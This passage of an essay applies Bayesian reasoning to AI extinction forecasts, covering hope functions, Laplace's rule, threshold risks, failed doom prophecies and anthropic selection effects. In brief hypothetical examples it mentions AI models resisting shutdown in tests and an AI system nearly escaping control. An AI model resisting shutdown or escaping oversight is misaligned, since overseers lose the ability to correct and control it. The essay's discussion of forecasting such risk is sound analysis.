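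Survival to 2036 does almost nothing to settle the argument between late danger and near safety. It had a 98% chance on one view and a 100% chance on the other, for a likelihood ratio of 1.02. The two views start with equal weights and end at 0.44 and 0.45, although they differ by 38 points on the risk still to come.

### Smaller overall but nearer

After a deadline passes, a forecaster may say that the total risk has shrunk but the danger is closer. Both claims can be true, even if together they sound like an excuse. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain the pattern with the example of a search for a lost letter.

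There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers. If it is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time. To follow the probabilities, imagine ten equally likely drawers, of which two are locked. After *i* empty drawers, 10 − *i* are left and 8 − *i* of them are unlocked, so

chance that the letter is in the desk = (8 − *i*) / (10 − *i*),

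chance that it is in the next drawer = 1 / (10 − *i*).

| Empty drawers so far | In the desk | In the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Falk and colleagues call these two changing probabilities hope functions. With every empty drawer the long-term hope sinks and the short-term hope rises.

People find this hard. Of 61 students who answered one question of each kind, only 12 got both directions right, and none calculated the correct probabilities. Many held one of the probabilities fixed, including a student who wrote that the chance of the letter being in the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" Someone who gives the same probability of extinction by 2100 after each deadline passes safely makes the same mistake, unless other evidence justifies it. The mistake is very small if they had assigned little risk to the period before those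 deadlines.

Falk and colleagues also discuss a case from a Graham Greene novel. Dr Fischer invites six guests to pull one Christmas cracker each, and one of the six crackers may contain a bomb. If the guests think a bomb is 50% likely, the first to pull faces a risk of 1 in 12. After five safe pulls, the chance that there is a bomb has dropped to 1 in 7, but any bomb must be in the last cracker, so the last guest faces a 1-in-7 risk. One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. She gains nothing, because before anyone pulls, each position in the queue carries the same 1-in-12 risk.

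Applied to extinction, each drawer stands for a year. If a 20% risk is spread evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, each year starts with about 0.27 points. The hazard rate rises with each safe year, but only to 0.34% by the last year. The rise is small because the forecast started with an 80% chance of no extinction by 2100. A forecaster with a 20% total therefore can't use the hope function alone to argue that the danger has come much closer.

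A large rise is possible only if the forecaster expected more danger later all along. In the earlier late-risk example, seven safe years lower the ten-year total from 10% to 8.7%, and the hazard rate then rises fifteenfold, from 0.2% to 3% a year. "Smaller overall but nearer" is accurate there, and people can check it if the forecaster published the yearly figures in advance. It would be wrong in the three-view example, where the average risk falls from about 1.1% a year until 2036 to 0.3% a year afterwards, so the danger becomes smaller and less urgent.

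Both chances can also fall. Falk and colleagues imagine a professor so absent-minded that she forgets which drawers she has tried. If she picks one at random every time, seven failures lower the chance that the letter is in the desk to 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next try from 10% to 7.6%. The second chance falls too because her failures make the letter less likely to be in the desk without helping her rule out any drawers.

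### A constant but unknown yearly risk

AI risk would resemble the absent-minded search if the chance of extinction were the same every year and nobody knew what it was. Each year without extinction would then be evidence against the higher rates. The classic formula for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* years a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) of happening in the next.

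The rule follows from Bayes' rule and one assumption, which is that before any evidence comes in, every yearly probability *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* quiet years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so each value of *p* ends up with a weight proportional to that. The average value is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

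The estimate falls every year even though the risk never changes. Ord (2023) writes in *The Lindy Effect*, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." He adds that the fall continues indefinitely only if the true rate might be arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who is sure that AI carries a risk of at least 0.1% a year will never lower their estimate below 0.1%, however long humanity lasts.

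Taken literally, the rule gives absurd results for AI. If we count yearly trials from the release of ChatGPT four years ago, the probability of extinction next year is 1/6, or 17%. The result also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, describe two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and estimates a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a version that doesn't depend on the unit, in which the chance of *t* more quiet years after *n* quiet years is 1/(1 + *t*/*n*), or 50% for the seismologists.

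Their version still depends on when the count begins. It gives a 71% chance of extinction within ten years if the count starts with ChatGPT, and 12.5% if it starts in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* traces the high estimates to the rule's starting point, a 50% chance in the first year. It recommends choosing a more sensible first-year probability and estimating the next year's risk after *n* safe years as 1/(*n* + *M* + 2), with *M* set to match that probability. If the first-year risk is 1%, *M* is 98, and ten safe years lower the estimate to 1/110, or 0.91%. Safe years lower the estimate proportionally less when the first-year risk is smaller, so a risk of 0.1% falls only to 0.099% after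 ten of them.

Years of survival are good evidence against a high yearly risk of extinction, but weak evidence about whether the risk is low or very low. Humanity would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years at a constant risk of 10% a year, a 90% chance at 1%, and a 99% chance at 0.1%. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) applied this reasoning to the arrival of human-level AI. The 56 years without it since the Dartmouth conference made a 10% yearly chance of its arrival very implausible, but barely changed the relative plausibility of a 200-year wait and a two-million-year wait. The paper offered this only as a starting point, to combine with other evidence. Relying on it alone would have left forecasters badly prepared for the next decade, because the chance of building such AI kept rising.

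### Risk that begins at a threshold

Many people who fear extinction from AI think the yearly risk is close to zero until AI passes some level of capability, and then jumps. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, follows Nick Bostrom in calling this a step risk, and applies the idea to the creation of the first superintelligence. A step risk is much like the step hazard in Gan's model.

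If the danger is a step risk, surviving the years before the step is no evidence about how dangerous the step will be. For example, the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, didn't collapse in the 1990s, but that doesn't show it is sturdy, because it hadn't been built yet. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* uses this example to argue for counting only the years after an event became much more likely.

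I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off a cycle of rapid improvement, or an "intelligence explosion". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) wrongly counts the sixty years since then without an explosion as evidence against the risk. No such machine existed for most of those years, and probably none did in any of them. The long wait is evidence about how hard it is to build such a machine, but it can't show what would happen afterwards.

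To see how much depends on the threshold, suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses. On the first, AI that crosses the threshold has an 80% chance of killing everyone by the deadline. On the second, it has a 5% chance. Below the threshold there is no risk on either. The deadline passes safely, but people may be unsure whether AI ever crossed the threshold:

| Chance that AI had crossed the threshold | Belief in the 80% hypothesis after survival |
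|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 100% | 17% |

Surviving the same deadline can thus be either worthless or strong evidence. Two people who disagree only about whether AI was already dangerous enough to test the theory will draw very different conclusions from surviving it. The first column shows the chance people would have given before taking survival into account.

In intermediate cases, the danger grows gradually. Ord shows that even if the hazard rate rises as a power of time, such as its square or cube, uncertainty about its scale can make expected remaining survival time lengthen with every safe year. Exponential growth is too fast for this to happen. If the hazard starts at one unit and doubles every year, the first ten years total 1,023 units and the eleventh alone adds 1,024. Surviving a decade would then show only that people can get through about as much danger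 as the next year holds.

Years without a catastrophe before a threshold is crossed may also lower the risk, if people use them well. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, crossing the threshold in 2036 would carry a 36% risk. Without the research, the risk would still be 50%, even after fourteen years of survival.

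### Which level of capability would count

Someone can use the threshold view to avoid ever admitting they were wrong. If 2036 passes without human extinction, they can say that AI had not yet reached the dangerous level, and they can say the same in 2046.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, bring this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and none that people can test on earlier systems. The objection is a good one, though they are hardly neutral. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, and they open by saying that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

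Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI. If humanity built it and survived, they would be wrong. That test is useful only if people can agree on when AI has become superhuman and how long to wait after that. A Lawfare review of their book lists three questions they leave unsettled, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there is a sharp line. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but can't take over the world. If AI passes through many such stages, they argue, developers can find and fix problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the opposing view. Even if AI advances smoothly, there is still a gap between failures that people survive and can learn from and a failure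 that "kills the observer".

The comment is right that gradual progress still leads to a first encounter with a system able to kill everyone. But it also means more stages before that encounter, and anyone who thought one of those stages might be deadly has to revise their estimate once that stage turns out not to be.

Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that AI kills everyone, with 10% at each of four levels of capability: AI that automates coding, AI that automates AI research, AI that beats people at all cognitive work, and AI far beyond that. If AI spends long enough at the first two levels without killing everyone, the total should fall to 25%, while the chance of extinction at the third level should rise to 12.5%. The total can stay at 40% only if the forecaster finds new reasons for worry or keeps adding more advanced levels at which extinction could happen.

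Another forecaster could honestly put most of the weight on the last level. If they assign 1%, 1%, 3% and 35% to the four levels, passing the first two safely lowers their total only from 40% to 38.8%. They would have little to explain if automated research turned out to be harmless, but they also couldn't treat its arrival as the moment of danger, only as a sign that the later levels may be close.

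At least one participant in an online debate about AI risk committed to putting p(doom) below 1% if humanity survived for six months after AI became able to write non-trivial papers in mathematics and physics. Another participant thought "non-trivial" was too vague. A paper written purely by AI that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, would at least have been a criterion definite enough to disagree with.

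AI has since come close to that stricter test. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs accept every step.

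If the waiting period began with that announcement, it ends on May 20, 2027. But a person also worked on the proof, so the period may not have begun. Or it may have begun earlier, because AI was already producing new mathematics before November. Physics may need a separate date. Even a forecaster who names a level and a waiting period can leave plenty of room for argument afterwards.

The promised revision was also much too large for most people. Someone whose estimate starts at 20% and falls below 1% after six safe months must have assigned more than 19 of those 20 percentage points to extinction within the six months. As another participant objected, surviving that period would rule out the fastest routes to extinction and leave the slower ones nearly as likely as before.

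A better commitment would name a level that people can recognize, a waiting period and a new estimate. For example: "If humanity is still alive after AI has done all the research at the leading AI companies for five years, I will cut my probability of extinction by 2100 from 30% to 15%." If 30% is the forecaster's estimate at the start of the five years, the formula implies about an 18% chance of extinction within that period. A forecaster who thinks 18% is far too high should promise a smaller cut.

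## The argument that failed doom predictions discredit new ones

Many people dismiss warnings about AI without estimating any probabilities. They point out that others have predicted the end of the world before and have always been wrong. Their argument has four steps:

1. People have repeatedly predicted that technology would bring catastrophe by a near date.
2. The dates passed without the catastrophe.
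3. Sources whose predictions fail deserve less trust.
4. People should therefore discount the present warnings about AI.

Most of the people now warning about AI did not make the earlier predictions, so the failure of those predictions does not by itself discredit the new warnings. A skeptic also has to show that the new warnings share whatever made the old ones fail.

### The long record of expected apocalypses

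Ben Landau-Taylor makes the best case for this argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium. After the First World War, politicians and writers across the West expected new weapons to destroy civilization. The former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through attacks from the air. After 1945 people feared nuclear weapons, then overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution, global warming and now AI.

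The expected mechanism also kept changing. People first thought nuclear explosions would end civilization, then feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, and in the 1980s feared a "nuclear winter" caused by soot blocking the sun. Landau-Taylor concludes that public demand for such stories stays steady even when one of them proves wrong.

This objection is serious because a warning is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to give it when the danger is real. If every important technology attracts predictions of doom, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the predictions are almost worthless as evidence. But that is only a reason to ignore the warnings. Someone who gave extinction from AI a 3% chance on technical grounds, before hearing any warnings, should still give it 3%.

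Skeptics also overstate how consistently new technologies have provoked fears of doom. At a conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Yet Palladium describes no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War, even as trains and electric light transformed cities. Some later fears, including those of self-replicating nanotechnology and particle accelerator accidents, never spread widely. When a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, claiming that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists agreed that the collider was safe. AI researchers have not reached a similar agreement about AI, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as something every technology attracts.

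### What people actually predicted

At the same conference, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" among AI safety advocates, saying "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". This is a run of failed predictions only if someone predicted that those systems would end the world.

Failed predictions of human extinction from AI are hard to find. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked for a link to any falsified prediction about AI danger, and a critic of the safety advocates replied, "I'd have no idea where to find them". People often cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the full release of its language model GPT-2, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI could surpass humans in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that prediction failed before 2043. Matt Clifford's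 two-year warning from the same year was about what AI would be able to do, and explicitly not about everyone dying.

Many supposed predictions were calls for caution. People can want an AI model tested without predicting that it is dangerous, just as an inspector can check a bridge before it opens without predicting that it will collapse. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to test the largest models for serious dangers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander describes critics who count caution as failed prediction, saying that safety advocates feared each earlier size of model and were wrong each time.

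Even a real prediction loses little credibility when the event doesn't happen if the predicted probability was low. Alexander's example is the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the West gave Ukraine more advanced arms. Suppose that under one theory each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, under another it has no chance, and a reader thinks the two theories equally likely. After three new weapons and no strike, the reader should still assign the first theory a probability of 0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1), or 48.5%.

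Safety advocates have made mistakes that help explain this argument. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed strict requirements for models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, although developers had already released models above that level. The proposal makes later thresholds easier to ridicule, even though it was not a failed prediction.

Some people did predict disaster. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned of exhausted resources and worsening pollution, was more careful. As Palladium explains, careful authors call their work a model or an illustration, and then activists, journalists and novelists retell it without the qualifications. Landau-Taylor thinks the original authors deserve some of the blame, because they are usually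 happy to lend their authority to the popular version. Blaming them is reasonable when they promote that version themselves, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has done since 1947 with its Doomsday Clock. But it would be unfair to blame Evan Hubinger in 2031 because other people had changed his ten-year forecast into one for 2030.

### Disasters that somebody prevented

A date can also pass safely because people took a warning seriously. In the 1990s programmers realized that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might fail on January 1, 2000. Companies and governments spent years fixing this "Y2K bug," and little went wrong. Governments also limited the damage to the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals responsible. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten complain that skeptics now cite both cases as false alarms.

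"We prevented it" is also a convenient excuse, so it needs to be checked against cases where nobody acted. One commenter had expected serious damage from Y2K because they estimated that about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare. Those businesses had few problems, which suggests that the danger was exaggerated. But another commenter proposed that they were using standard software that its makers had already fixed.

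Ehrlich can't use this excuse, because he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programs. Forecasters of AI extinction could use it after a worldwide slowdown, but nobody could check it in the same way, since there would be no world without the slowdown to compare with ours.

### A drug at rising doses

The third premise is that failed predictions make a source less trustworthy. Alexander tests it with a story about a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient then calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

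The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill. Each safe dose showed only that the lethal dose was higher, and the next dose was larger and more dangerous. Alexander thinks warnings about successive AI models are similar, because each model is more capable than the ones people have already found safe.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked the obvious question: how many safe doses would it take before the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless? One reply was that the doctor should start with a probability for each possible lethal dose and update from there. Here is one such set of starting probabilities, with a 10% chance that none of the doses is lethal:

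| Dose | Initial chance that this is the smallest lethal dose | Risk of taking it if all smaller doses were safe | Chance, just before taking it, that no dose listed is lethal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 250 mg | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 500 mg | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| 1,000 mg | 30% | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 mg | 30% | 75% | 25% |

The doctor is right to object more strongly each time. But the chance that the drug is harmless also rises, from 10% to 25%, and a doctor who never mentions this hides half of the result. If the patient survives 2,000 mg, the doctor was wrong about the drug. The doctor would then need a new reason to warn about 4,000 mg, because the original estimate included no chance of a lethal dose above 2,000 mg.

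Confidence can fall very slowly at first. Another commenter imagined someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely. After 500 days without the event, that person should still be 98% sure. After 900 days the figure is 91%, and after 990 it is about 50%.

Confidence in a person who makes high estimates should fall much faster. In Alexander's example, a pundit called Penny Panic warns before every election that the Republicans will set up a dictatorship if they win. Suppose she gives this a 90% chance per term, a listener gives it almost none, and the listener initially thinks that he and Penny are equally likely to be right. The listener's estimate should start at 45% and fall to 0.09% after three Republican terms without a dictatorship. If Penny had said 2%, those three terms would barely have changed the listener's estimate.

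A listener who stops trusting Penny only returns to the estimate they would have had without her. Alexander compares her to a pundit who keeps announcing that Fidel Castro is about to die. When the pundit is wrong, listeners should go back to the mortality tables to estimate Castro's chance of dying, rather than conclude that he is immortal.

Alexander says the drug example applies only when the danger grows over time, as it does with doses and old age but not with successive elections. The example also works only if a lethal dose exists, which is a safe assumption for drugs because even water is toxic in large enough amounts. Alexander argues that it would be surprising if AI systems in 2500 still could not hack important infrastructure or help terrorists. But someone can accept that and still doubt that AI will ever be able to kill everyone. The example is therefore a good argument for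 testing each new model, since testing is justified if harm is merely possible, but a much weaker argument for any particular probability of extinction.

Patients can also develop a tolerance to a drug. One commenter argued that gradual progress in AI makes the next step safer in a similar way, because many people with slightly weaker systems could stop one person with a stronger system if they had practiced on earlier attacks. Another replied that this works only if the defenders can trust their own systems and cooperate.

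### Which past predictions to compare

Skeptics who cite past failures have to decide which predictions to count. Religious prophecies of the end of the world are the longest series of failures, and warnings from scientists who built a dangerous technology are the shortest. The choice matters a lot under Laplace's rule of succession, where if *s* of *n* predictions came true, the next has a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of coming true.

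| Past predictions counted | Number | Came true | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end of the world (number assumed) | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Expected technological apocalypses, counted by mechanism | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| The same fears, grouped as modern war, nuclear weapons and industry | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| The eight mechanisms, counting mass death as success | 8 | 1 | 20% |
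| Fears of nuclear extinction among the scientists who built the bomb | 1 | 0 | 33% |

These figures differ by a factor of 67 only because of which cases go on the list. None of them is a serious estimate of the risk from AI, since the rule works badly with so few cases and some of these dangers, such as nuclear war, remain. The zeros in the rows about extinction are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody could have drawn up the list if one of those predictions had come true.

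The eight mechanisms, all from Landau-Taylor's essay, are interwar weapons, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. The one success in the fourth row is the fear of modern war. Baldwin was wrong about the end of European civilization, but war did come, air forces destroyed cities, and about 7% of Europe's population died. That is many times the one-million-death threshold in the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks, so his warning would have been correct by that standard.

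How well the comparison holds depends on why the earlier predictions failed. Religious prophets usually offered no physical mechanism that anyone could examine. People who reject their predictions for that reason can reject AI forecasts on the same grounds only if the proposed route to extinction is equally baseless, which is the point in dispute.

Ehrlich's famine predictions are a more useful comparison. He had scientific training and proposed a mechanism, but he badly underestimated how much farmers could increase production. People who forecast extinction from AI could likewise be underestimating how well societies will adapt. Ehrlich later helped organize the campaign to spread the theory of nuclear winter. His failed forecast gave listeners good reason to trust him less on that subject, but no reason to distrust scientists who had never predicted a famine.

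Nuclear war is a different case, because the bombs worked as people feared, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945, perhaps because of deterrence, diplomacy or luck. Whatever the reason, this doesn't show that a nuclear war would have been harmless. The lesson for AI is about whether people can avoid building or using something dangerous.

Earlier alarms about AI are the closest comparison, but they include few predictions of extinction by a date that has passed. Researchers have a longer record of expecting human-level AI too soon, and periods of disappointment known as "AI winters" followed. That record is a reason to doubt early dates for powerful AI, but it has little bearing on what such AI would do.

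One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that most people really rely on a simpler rule, that threats usually come to nothing when the person describing them would gain from being believed. The rule is sensible, and it gives more reason to doubt company executives than to doubt employees who gave up pay to speak out.

### Tetlock's list of defenses

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how political experts explain their failed forecasts. According to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory, he compared how the experts revised their beliefs with the revisions Bayes' rule required, and cataloged the defenses they used to protect those beliefs. These included claims that the timing was off, that the predicted event had nearly happened, or that the expert had been unlucky. Experts also argued that a condition of the forecast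 had not been met, or that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safer side.

Any of these defenses can be true. The table gives versions that a forecaster of AI extinction might use:

| Defense | Example | What would make it credible |
|---|---|---|
| Off on timing | "The danger is real, but AI progress was slower than I expected" | The forecaster had put much of the probability after the deadline |
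| It nearly happened | "An AI system almost escaped our control" | Outsiders confirmed the near miss, and the forecaster had said beforehand what would count as one |
| Bad luck | "I said 60%, and the other 40% happened" | Other events to which the forecaster gave 60% happen about that often |
| Condition not met | "I assumed nobody would slow down" | The original forecast stated the condition |
| The right mistake | "It is better to warn too early than too late" | An early warning costs much less than a late one |

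Bad luck soon stops being a plausible explanation for repeated failed forecasts. If someone correctly gives each of five independent disasters a 60% chance, the chance that none happens is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

"The right mistake" is a defence of taking precautions, not of the forecast. A person who buys fire insurance and has no fire did not waste the money, but if they believed there was a 90% chance of a fire, they were probably wrong. Likewise, someone can have been right to campaign for AI safety even if their estimate of the probability of extinction was wrong. If listeners learn that a forecaster prefers to err towards alarm, they should expect the forecaster's next estimate to be too high.

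### How to tell revision from evasion

A forecaster who publishes probabilities for several dates in advance cannot later invent a distribution that suits the outcome. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 2% chance by 2028, 10% by 2032 and 25% by 2100 can fairly say in 2033 that they had always placed most of the risk after 2032. Someone who had said only that AI would "soon" kill everyone can't show this. The AI Futures Project's changes to its dates for powerful AI are easier to defend because it published the changes with its reasons.

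By the survival formula, this forecaster's total should also fall, from 25% to 16.7%. If they publish 25% again, they should be able to name new evidence that makes up the difference.

The same check works when a forecaster changes the mechanism. Someone in 1960 might have given nuclear war a 30% chance of causing extinction through fallout, then learned that fallout cannot cover the whole planet. Repeating 30% in the 1980s because of nuclear winter could have been an honest revision, since the climate models were new, but it would have been evasion if they had adopted the new mechanism only to keep the old number. Palladium suggests that much of the public did something like this. Its account is one-sided, though, and some climate scientists still think soot from a large nuclear war could cause widespread famine.

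Finally, before they know the result, forecasters should name an observation that would count against their view. "I will lower my estimate if AI stays safe" is too vague. "I expect models that can do a month of research unsupervised to resist shutdown in realistic tests, and I will halve my estimate if they don't" is specific enough for other people to check.

### What happened when a prophecy failed

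A famous psychological study has led many people to expect forecasters to evade such tests. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, the committed members then believed even more firmly and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with the facts.

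In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent out announcements of the flood months in advance, and a magazine had published them. The researchers' own notes describe members working hard to convert five teenage visitors before the prophecy failed. The group broke up soon afterwards.

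The researchers had also interfered. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and left the house, then returned and said his doubts had gone. It was only then that Martin wrote the message saying the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. Another observer invented psychic messages. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group, so it was a poor case for studying how believers behave when left alone.

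Other scholars had already failed to reproduce the result. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its prophecy failed, and of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), the scholar of religion J. Gordon Melton argued that failed prophecies tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that two of the five groups Melton counted as survivors fell apart at once and a third lost many members. Surviving groups are also easier to find and study.

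The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, and that the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after the flood prophecy failed. Kelly accepts that the leaders kept believing in aliens, but thinks only continued faith in the prophecy would support Festinger's claim. Flaws in one study also don't refute cognitive dissonance in general.

The case is therefore poor evidence that people who forecast extinction from AI will become more certain when a deadline passes. Those who gave extinction a 10% chance will also have less to explain than Martin, who had told her followers exactly when to expect the saucers. Forecasters are more likely to give up the date and keep the general belief, as Martin did. Within two years she was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, even with messages from aliens.

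## Whether survivors may count their survival as evidence

The survival formula treats being alive after a deadline as ordinary evidence. Some philosophers object to this kind of reasoning because extinction would leave no one to observe it, so anyone who checks is bound to find that humanity survived.

In a simple example, two hypotheses are equally likely: either a danger has a 50% chance of killing everyone by a deadline, or there is no danger. Out of 1,000 such situations, 500 are dangerous, and 250 of those end in extinction. People survive in the other 750, of which 250 are dangerous, so survivors who treat their survival as ordinary evidence should lower the probability of danger from one half to one third. If survival is uninformative, they should leave it at one half. The gap grows if the danger carries a fresh 50% risk at each of ten deadlines. After surviving all ten, people who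 count survival as evidence would put the probability of danger at about 0.1%, while those who don't would still put it at 50%.

Both sides can use Bayes' rule but disagree about what to treat as already known. If the danger is real, people had a 50% chance of surviving, but that chance is 100% given that somebody is there to check. Without the danger, both figures are 100%. The likelihood ratio in favor of safety is 2 if survivors start from what they knew before the deadline, and 1 if they take their own existence for granted.

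### Fish, aliens and centenarians

An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) introduces the idea with an analogy from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone uses a net that can't catch fish shorter than six inches, and catches a hundred fish, all longer than that. The catch is no evidence that the pond lacks smaller fish. Survivors seem to be in the same position, since they can only observe histories without an extinction.

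Bostrom's main example is the evolution of intelligent life. Its evolution on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had evolved. Even if they could ask every other intelligent species in the universe, each would say that intelligent life had evolved on its own planet. Without knowing how many planets there are, people couldn't learn from these answers how rare such planets are.

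Bostrom adds that our existence fails to distinguish between two hypotheses only if intelligent life would have evolved somewhere under both. If one hypothesis implied that the universe would probably be lifeless, the existence of any observers would be evidence against it. In the worked case, if humanity is alone, the dangerous hypothesis implies a 50% chance that no one survives, so survival is evidence against it.

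Survival would still be evidence if other inhabited planets faced the same danger. Some of those planets would almost certainly survive on either hypothesis, but people can identify their own planet before the deadline, and it has only a 50% chance of surviving if the dangerous hypothesis is true. The evolution of life on Earth is different, because nobody could have picked out Earth in advance as a place to test whether life evolves.

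Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains why the fishing comparison fails. The angler knows that her net has big holes and that she caught only big fish. Once she knows about the holes, the catch is no further evidence about whether the pond has small fish, and normally the holes are unrelated to what lives in the pond. But suppose someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. Then the big holes are evidence that there are no small fish, even though she couldn't have caught one. The existence of survivors is like the holes in this net, because the chance that anyone would survive depends on how great the danger was.

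Thomas makes the same point with a study of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from finding that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. People alive before a deadline are like the young people, because they entered the test before anyone knew the result.

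### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing fifty marksmen, all of whom fire and miss. The prisoner could shrug and say that if they hadn't missed, he wouldn't be there to wonder about it. Leslie thought this was plainly inadequate, and that the prisoner should suspect the marksmen of missing on purpose.

The numbers support Leslie. If each of the fifty marksmen has a one-in-ten chance of missing when he aims to kill, all fifty will miss by accident only once in 10^50 executions. A prisoner who survives should therefore be practically certain that there was a plot to spare him, even if he had put the chance of one at one in a million beforehand. If survival were uninformative, he would have to keep his estimate at one in a million.

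Leslie was addressing a debate about the constants of nature. If some of them had been slightly different, life could not have existed, and some people infer that a designer chose them. The philosopher Elliott Sober defends the selection objection to this inference. Observers can exist only if the constants are suitable for life, whether a designer chose them or they arose by chance. He argues that once we take our existence as given, the constants are certain to be suitable on both hypotheses, so their suitability favors neither.

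Critics reply that the same step would let the prisoner explain away his survival. A bystander who watches fifty marksmen miss can infer a plot, and it would be strange if the prisoner, who saw the same thing, could not. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (2025) argues that the objection from observation bias fails, as do several other objections to the design argument's starting point.

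The best defense of Sober's position separates the two cases by the order of events. The prisoner was alive before the marksmen fired, so he can take that as given and still treat his survival as an open question. We can't reason this way about the constants, because nobody was alive before they had their values. In a note, Sober assumes that the constants never change, but grants that if chance could switch them between suitable and unsuitable from moment to moment, their staying suitable would arguably favor design. Someone can therefore accept his objection about the constants and still count surviving a later danger as evidence.

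### The anthropic shadow

The selection objection also applies to natural disasters, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces of past ones. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that these estimates are too low for disasters that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors, because no one can observe a history in which that happened. They call this effect an "anthropic shadow".

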